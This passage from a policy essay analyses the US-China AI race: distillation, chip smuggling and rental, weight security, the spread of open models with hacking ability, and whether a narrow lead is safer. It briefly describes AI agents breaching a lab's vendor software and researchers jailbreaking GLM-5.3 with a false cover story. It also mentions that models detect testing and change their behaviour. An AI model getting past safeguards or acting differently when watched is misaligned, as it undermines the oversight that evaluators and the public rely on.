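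In its statement, the Commerce Ministry defends distillation more than it denies it, so the two governments may disagree mainly about whether it was wrong. The charge of double standards is partly fair, because American developers face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission. Even so, a company can reasonably object when customers use false accounts to break its terms of service.

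Chinese companies have likely carried out large-scale distillation, since three competing American companies and three agencies have reported it. How much it helped them is much less certain. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and the American companies want protection from cheaper competitors. DeepSeek has said it didn't deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's answers, though the web text it used may have contained some. Nobody has shown how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

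Copying is also hard to stop. On Anthropic's figures, the average fraudulent account had fewer than 700 exchanges, and a busy programmer could easily have more. The agencies suggest stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts active day and night. They also suggest giving suspected copiers vaguer answers or quietly switching them to a weaker model, but honest customers flagged by mistake would then be paying for worse work. A company could stop the copying by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

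### Chips sold, smuggled and rented

Chips make every other leak more useful, because a state needs them to run stolen models, test stolen methods and train on distilled answers. But they don't reveal how to build a model, and a state that gets them still can't make such chips itself. The ones it has will also become outdated.

Some of the chips reach China legally. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there since December 2025 in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales. Others are smuggled in. In one of the best-proved cases, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which then required a licence for export to China.

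The total is far less certain. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, Reuters later examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices and other documents, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings and power supplies, so the chips alone were worth less.

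The most prominent suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years (Silberling, 2026, *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*). *Was It Really the Affair?* (NDTV Profit, 2026) cites a report that a network of companies tied to a former Megaspeed executive helped move at least $7.5 billion worth to China. In 2024 an American official visiting a Malaysian data centre found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, which raised suspicions that someone planned to send it on (Expansión, 2026, *Crónica de una renuncia*).

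No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026) reports that Singapore has been investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, and that Malaysia opened its own investigation in November 2026. American intelligence officials also suspected that the former executive, who knew Nvidia's then chief executive, was gathering information for Beijing. China denies this. The US attorney general said in November that his department had reached no conclusion, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company secrets were compromised.

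Chinese companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them. A customer in Beijing can send a training job to a data centre in Malaysia and receive the finished weights over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Megaspeed also offered computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Renting is riskier for the customer than owning, because the provider can cut off access and may be able to see roughly what the customer is doing.

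American export rules covered shipping chips but did not clearly cover renting them out. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or any of about twenty other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

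The rule can also apply to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre must get permission if it later starts renting its chips to a restricted customer. Suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve restricted customers must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions themselves, according to The Vanguard USA.

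DeepSeek's V3 run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, so 750 comparable chips would need about five months to repeat it. The 750-chip limit therefore rules out training a frontier model at one site, but still allows training a model like the best Chinese ones of late 2024. Data centres that share work count as one, but twenty separate sites with 700 chips each might stay under the limit while giving one customer 14,000 chips. These would be awkward to use for a single training run but would work well for running finished models.

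It's too early to tell whether the rule works. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law to control remote access, which suggests doubt about whether it already had that power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule repeals a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models, part of a Biden-era regulation that the government never enforced. The repeal makes little difference to theft, because thieves would have ignored the requirement anyway.

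### How well do laboratories protect themselves?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
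| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on routine business | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The last two levels matter most in a race between states. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably make stealing a rival's best model a priority rather than a routine operation. Nevo and colleagues thought that no laboratory could reach level 5 with 2024 technology, and that reaching it would take years and help from national security agencies.

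There doesn't seem to be a newer public rating of the leading laboratories on this scale. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter security standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated states, which would put its aim at around level 3. Shortly before the standard took effect, the company narrowed it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

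The most recent judgement comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments," he said in Toronto in November 2026 (quoted by Hayes, in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*). Christiano is well placed to know, but a remark at a lecture is weaker evidence than an audit would be.

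In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells hacking and defence services to the US government, tried to break into Anthropic under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers attacked Anthropic's own software for several days and failed. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents got in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Inc. Russia reports that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

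Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its source code or weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. The agents weren't necessarily better hackers than the people, since they attacked an easier target. But a spy would also choose the easier target. Anthropic seems to guard its internal messages much less well than its weights, and those messages can contain algorithmic secrets.

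A company can protect its model's weights by keeping few copies, letting few people near them, and requiring two people to approve any access. It can also vet staff, look for unusual behaviour, and limit how fast data leaves its network. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. These measures do little to stop someone from passing on an idea they remember.

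### Haste and theft make each other worse

Most of these defences slow research down. Engineers have to wait for permission, work on machines without internet access, and do without convenient software. They can't freely discuss a problem with colleagues who might know the answer. In September 2026 a developer resigned from Anthropic and said the company was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*. Companies use such services because they save time, which matters more in a race.

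Poor security in turn makes the race more intense. Suppose that Arden leads Boral by 24 months, and that Boral has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing everything. The chance that Arden's lead survives for 24 months is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29 percent. With a monthly risk of 1 percent, it would be about 79 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A leader in this position has a reason not to stop. If Arden pauses for six months of safety tests, there is about a 26 percent chance that a thief steals its model during the pause and draws level with it. The risk of theft would be the same if Arden kept working, but Arden would soon improve on the stolen model. It may therefore decide to use its lead before it loses it.

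Better security makes theft less likely, but it also slows research, which is hardest on projects with the least time. Suppose strict security cuts the monthly risk of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent but slows Arden's research by a fifth, shortening its lead by 2.4 months over a year. The table, which again uses invented figures, shows the average lead that remains after a year, assuming that any theft wipes out the lead completely.

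| Lead at the start | With weak security | With strict security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.6 months | 0.5 months |

Strict security is worth the delay it causes when a project has a year's lead, but not when it has three months', because the delay would use up most of the lead that security is supposed to protect. If the leading American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, and of each other, they may neglect security even though they know that thieves are interested. A rule that made all of them adopt the same protections would remove part of the problem, since none would fall behind its American rivals, but they would all still lose time to China.

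### What the atomic spies gained

However, a thief may not be able to use what it steals. People who build complicated things rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice that they can't easily write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that bomb designers depended on such knowledge so heavily that humanity could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skills die out.

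The Soviet bomb partly supports the objection. Fuchs was one of several spies in the American project, and Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, also passed on information about the bomb's design. Yet the Soviet Union needed four more years after June 1945 to test a bomb, because even with this information it had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium.

Spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme time. The historian David Holloway estimates that they saved it one to two years. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, while a lighter and more powerful Soviet design was not ready for testing until September 1951. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress concluded that the spies had brought the programme forward by at least 18 months. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, is more sceptical, because a shortage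 of uranium held the programme back more than a lack of information about the design did.

If Holloway is right, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies instead of four, so they shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Chips may now limit how fast a rival can use what it has stolen, as uranium did then.

The comparison with atomic espionage does not hold for model weights. Fuchs supplied a description of the bomb, which Soviet engineers still had to build. Someone who steals weights has the finished model and can run copies on as many chips as they have. They need tacit knowledge only to build the next model, and the stolen one might help with that too. Chinese developers also have practical experience, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, and if they are only about seven months behind, even a theft that saved them one year would put them ahead.

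The objection is much stronger for the kind of material Ding took. Zhisuan's claim that it could simply replicate Google's supercomputer was a sales pitch, and a start-up without Google's engineers and suppliers might have had little use for Google's documents.

### Would expected leaks calm the race?

Leaks could also weaken the reason to race. If a state expects its rival to steal whatever it builds, coming first is worth less. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that accelerates gains 3 when first place is worth 10 and second place nothing. If there is an even chance that the loser steals the technology, in which case the two share the prize equally, the gain falls to 1.5. If hasty development also leaves each side worse off by 2, a country no longer benefits from accelerating as long as the other side holds back.

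The prospect of theft can discourage racing only if both governments expect the theft and it would come soon enough to matter. A government in the lead that thinks it can gain a decisive advantage within weeks won't be deterred by a theft that might happen next year, and may hurry more. The government that is behind can save money by stealing its rival's research, but it can't be sure the theft will succeed, so it will probably keep a programme of its own.

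Governments that discover a leak also don't seem to conclude that racing is pointless. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. American military leaders, who knew he had worked on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, asked President Truman in February for an all-out effort to build one, and Truman agreed in March. The Soviet test was probably a bigger reason for this than the leak. But nobody in Washington seems to have argued that there was no hurry to build the hydrogen bomb because the Soviets would steal it too.

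## How do dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leaders?

A criminal gang or a small state can usually get dangerous capabilities without stealing a frontier model. It can pay for access to one, download a free model that is a few months behind, or wait until building something similar becomes cheap. It might also buy stolen weights from the thief. A race makes all of this easier, because developers in a hurry release their models sooner, and those that are behind may give theirs away.

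### What leaked hacking tools did in 2017

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed in secret. One of them, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over a Windows computer over a network, without anyone clicking a bad link. A month later, a program called WannaCry used it to copy itself from one computer to the next, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's health-service trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

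In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue and other methods in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The security company Symantec later found that Chinese hackers had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The hackers attacked a small number of targets without causing a worldwide outbreak, and the worst damage came after the tools were public.

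Microsoft released a free fix in March 2017, eight weeks before WannaCry, but most victims hadn't installed it. EternalBlue relied on flaws in one piece of software, so a single update could stop it. An AI model that finds new flaws would remain useful to attackers after each update, although defenders could use the same model to find the flaws first.

### Paying customers, cheaper copies and second-hand thefts

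Most people who use a frontier model pay the developer for access, and criminals can do the same. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts, which a developer can do as long as its model runs only on servers it controls. But criminals could also get access through resellers and false identities, which Chinese companies allegedly used for distillation. Developers in a race have a reason to be lenient, since sales fund the next model and strict checks could send customers to a competitor.

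Building a model with a given level of ability also gets cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods and chips improve. If a model costs $100 million today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year, matching it would cost about $11 million after two years and little more than $1 million after four, which a large criminal group could afford. Running a capable model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

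Competition speeds up the spread of these capabilities. Chinese developers who can't get enough chips have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, and they publish many of these methods. On 27 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, along with a technical report and three of the technologies behind its training, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

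Each theft of a model adds an organisation that could lose a copy. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of losing the model in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten holders loses it is about 40 percent. Racing states would also want to give their best models, including stolen ones, to armed forces and contractors, some of whom would guard them less carefully than the developer did.

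### Why would anyone give a model away?

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service in mid-July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. This is useful for a developer in a country that can't buy as many advanced chips as it wants.

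A developer that is behind also gives up less money than the leader would by making its model free, because the customers who will pay most want the best model. In return it gets users, programmers who write tools for the model, and people who find its faults. Some of them may later pay for support or a more convenient version.

A free model can hurt a rival, too. Suppose Boral's best AI company could earn 2 by selling access to its model, while its competitor in Arden earns 10. If the Boral company gives the model away, it loses the 2, but some of the competitor's customers switch and the competitor's earnings fall to 6. A company that cared only about its own income would keep selling. But Boral's government might pay it 2 to publish the weights, because the competitor would then have 4 less to spend on its next model.

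The state can also gain influence abroad. A foreign ministry or bank that builds its services around a Chinese model will probably adopt the next version too, and its staff will get used to Chinese tools. This influence is limited because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. That gives some customers a reason to choose a Chinese model over one from an American company that can cut them off overnight.

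Chinese officials clearly like the publicity. Two days after the launch, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 to foreign readers. This doesn't mean that officials ordered the release, which also made commercial sense. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its models, so it has a lot to lose from free competitors.

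The developers of open-weight models also race one another. Z.ai, another Beijing company, had the open model that was best at hacking in June 2026. Moonshot took the lead in July, and Z.ai took it back in August. If either had withheld a model because it was dangerous, many of its users could have moved to the other's. However, developers may become less willing to give their models away as they succeed. A developer with the best model in the world could charge for it, and Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed.

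### How far behind are open models?

Researchers can measure this lag the same way as China's, by comparing the release dates of models that scored about equally well. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests. Epoch AI used its combined index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking-only version of it. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are Z.ai's models of June and August 2026.

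| Who measured it | Ability | Open model | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
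| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measurements all show a lag of months, but they agree on little else. In CAISI's tests, open models are further behind in general capabilities than in hacking, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. The US government also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

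UK AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, and don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI probably underrated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Public tests may overrate them, since developers can train their models to do well on those tests.

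An attacker might also prefer a slightly worse model because it's cheaper. UK AISI paid $12.50 per exercise for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on exercises that both models always solved. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt at a harder task had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of the 45 would almost certainly succeed, unless earlier failures had set off an alarm.

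Criminals seem to notice new models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards. These discussions aren't evidence of an attack, but they suggest that defenders will get little warning beyond the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones.

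### Did an open model finish the simulated attack?

One of UK AISI's tests allows a rough check of these figures. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A closed model first finished it in April 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind, one of them should have finished it between August and November.

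*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights.

A single success could be luck, though. A model with only a 3 percent chance of finishing would still finish at least once in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, the best of which finished six or seven times out of ten. K3 did worse on a test of turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. It never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

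GLM-5.3 is a better match for the closed models of April. In tests by Anthropic, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The difference could easily be due to chance. Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a lag roughly in line with UK AISI's figures.

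Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in making free ones look dangerous. But the security firm Irregular also found rapid improvement. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of a set of long attack scenarios. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one, and by October GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13. Closed models did much better in Irregular's tests, although the scenarios weren't identical. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12.

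These tests are also easier than attacking a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately left open. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gave it access and told it to attack. Many clinics, schools and town councils have networks like that.

### Why biology needs separate evidence

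Someone who wants to use a model for hacking needs only a computer, but making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

The best evidence on what AI adds for beginners is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without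 it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that outcome. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

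The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. It didn't test trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can already do the practical work and would recognise a bad answer. It also didn't test a group with years to practise, or any model from 2026, and no published trial of this kind seems to have done so. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is no substitute for such trials, because a model may be near the frontier in programming and well behind it in virology.

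Developers of open models can make them less useful for building biological weapons by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their model still lacked most of this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out, but it could use such information when supplied in a prompt. The method is less promising for hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

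Mistakes in biology are also harder to put right. Microsoft could send out a fix for EternalBlue in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone. A low chance of helping someone start an epidemic could therefore justify keeping a model closed, even if the same chance of helping a thief would not.

### What open models are good for

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside developer. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated,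 because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

The WannaCry attack supports Papadatos's argument, since a free fix didn't protect the hospitals that hadn't installed it. Better tools are likely to help well-run organisations most and leave the others more exposed. But both groups would be worse off if only criminals had capable models.

Open models also spread control. If two or three companies owned every capable model, they or their governments could decide which countries had access, and one of them might gain a decisive advantage. A small state with its own copy of a good model can't lose access to it in a trade dispute. Researchers need open weights too, because some safety experiments require changing a model's internals. UK AISI uses open models for this purpose, although it worries about them. The leaders keep an advantage even so,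 because they have more chips and get each ability months earlier.

Supporters of open models often argue about marginal risk, which is the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do. GLM-5.3 arrived a month after Kimi K3, and several closed models were already better at hacking than either, so publishing GLM-5.3 may have added little risk. This is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can justify a series of releases that together add a lot of risk. Suppose each new open model raises the number of groups able to attack a hospital by 10 percent. No single release would look alarming, but eight of them would more than double the number. In a race, developers release models quickly, and each can point to the previous developer's model as the reason its own adds so little.

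### Does holding a model back help?

A developer can delay the spread of an ability by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

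The value of the head start depends on how many of those flaws people fixed in time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the organisations that benefited. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement in its work both to the models and to better methods of directing them and filtering their reports. Outsiders can also develop such methods and apply them to an open model.

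Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, but the repaired code becomes public sooner. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start is therefore more useful if defenders can get fixes to users almost as soon as they publish them.

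Other developers can also shorten a leader's head start. By late July 2026, four closed models on general sale had finished "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI and CAISI. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers couldn't necessarily have used them that way. A company that keeps its best model from most customers loses sales to competitors that sell theirs widely, and in a close race it may not accept that loss for long.

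Z.ai tried a much shorter delay. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported at the time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to register before using their models most capable of hacking. The delay shows that a developer that gives its models away will sometimes hold one back for safety. But eight weeks wasn't long enough for many organisations to install the fix that would have stopped WannaCry, so two weeks can't have helped defenders much.

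Fasano and colleagues used simple methods, such as a false cover story, to get past the safeguards that Z.ai added in those two weeks. They succeeded in between 64 and 100 percent of attempts. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted either, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. Z.ai can't ban a user who runs the model on a private computer, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

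Restricted access leaves the developer with those options, but it also makes the developer decide who counts as a defender. The developer can easily identify large software companies, but is more likely to overlook a three-person team that maintains a program used by thousands of hospitals, or a power company in a poor country. Excluding people by nationality would be even cruder, because it would shut out honest engineers in friendly countries, while a hostile intelligence service could still get in by using someone else's name.

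Government rules have so far focused on the models that are easiest to control. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web). Extending it to American open-weight models would still leave out the open-weight models that were best at hacking in 2026, because companies in Beijing made them. The US government can ask American cloud companies not to host such a model, but people all over the world may already have copies.

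## Does a narrow lead make catastrophe more or less likely?

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, a narrow lead. People who disagree about whether such a lead makes the world safer are often comparing it with different alternatives.

A narrow lead probably makes catastrophe slightly less likely than no lead. A developer that is level with its rival falls behind as soon as it takes a precaution that slows it down. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, the level of safety a leader can maintain without falling behind grows in proportion to its lead. Stafford and colleagues found exceptions, because a rival that catches up may become more careful. A narrow lead leaves much less time for precautions than a wide one, though it may also frighten the rival less.

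Whether to race for a lead is a separate question. Someone can believe a two-year lead is safer than a two-month lead and still oppose racing for it, because the race might create more danger than the lead removes, or might end with a lead of only two months.

### The case for a healthy lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead was the main hope, and perhaps the only one, of getting through the arrival of superintelligence safely. His argument rests on five premises:

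1. A tight race forces both sides to hurry.
2. A lead gives the leader time that it could use to make its systems safer.
3. The leader will use the time for that.
4. The leader can keep its lead long enough.
5. Gaining the lead creates less danger than having it removes.

He thought that with a lead of two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With a lead of two years, it could deal with the dangers as they came up. He expected that the leader might have to "cash in" part of its lead by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe.

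If a country stops for six months, a 24-month lead shrinks to 18 months, but a four-month lead becomes a two-month deficit unless its rival slows down too. Working on safety without stopping also uses up the lead. If the leader moves a quarter of its effort to safety and its progress slows by a quarter, a four-month lead is gone after 16 months. Either way, the leader can put the equivalent of about four months of its whole effort into safety before its rival catches up. Its progress may slow somewhat less than this, because a developer can move its least productive researchers and chips first.

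Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports a wide lead, which the United States doesn't appear to have. A lead is also hard to use when its size is uncertain. The gap Epoch AI measured ranged from four to fourteen months, so a cautious government would have to plan as if it had four.

A country's lead can be larger than that of any one of its companies. If Anthropic paused development for six months, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before any Chinese company did. The United States can therefore use its lead to slow down only if its leading companies do so together, and each of them has a commercial reason not to.

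### Is time what safety research needs?

One objection is that safety researchers may need better models more than they need time. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research and achieve little. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before answering it.

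They answer that a race leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety work. This is a good answer, and it suggests that a lead is most valuable late, when models are capable enough that researchers can learn something useful from them but not yet too dangerous to study. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would come at about that point.

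How long a developer can slow down before losing its lead depends on how fast safety research moves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its best system is no more capable than the most capable system it knows how to handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arden's best system is at level 10 and Arden can handle level 12. If its system improves by one level a month and the level it can handle rises by half a level a month, the two meet after four months. From then on, Arden must halve its pace to stay safe. If Boral keeps advancing by one level a month, Arden loses a month of its lead every two months, so a two-month lead lasts another four months and a two-year lead lasts another four years.

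In this example, even a wide lead eventually runs out. It is enough only if researchers solve the problem before then, or if Boral slows down too. Nobody knows how long the problem would take to solve, so nobody can say whether a lead of two months or two years would be enough.

Arden must also notice when it has reached the limit. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A leader two years ahead might therefore continue past the limit because its tests had found nothing wrong.

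Technical research alone cannot prevent some dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several that could remain even if every system did what its owner wanted. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to machines that they could no longer take back control. Preventing this takes laws, institutions and public debate, which all move slowly, and secrecy makes them harder. If the leader pauses, the rest of the world gains at most as much time as the leader is ahead, because the rival then catches up. A few months might be enough to repair a training method, but few legislatures could pass a good law in that time.

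### Would the leader stop?

A government or company with time to spare might spend it on something other than safety, an objection Rendall and colleagues make to Aschenbrenner. They think the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intended. The White House accord of September 2026 shows some concern but doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

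OpenAI's record is discouraging. In 2023, when it seemed far ahead of its competitors, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, never kept the promise. The pauses of summer 2026 are better evidence that companies will sometimes stop, but they lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents.

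Stopping would also be hardest when Aschenbrenner thinks it would matter most. If the first improvement takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, a six-month pause at the start takes up the time needed for half an improvement. After the second improvement, the same pause takes up enough time for the third, the fourth and more. If a lead of months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thought, a government with that lead would, by pausing, give up a chance of lasting military superiority to run some extra tests.

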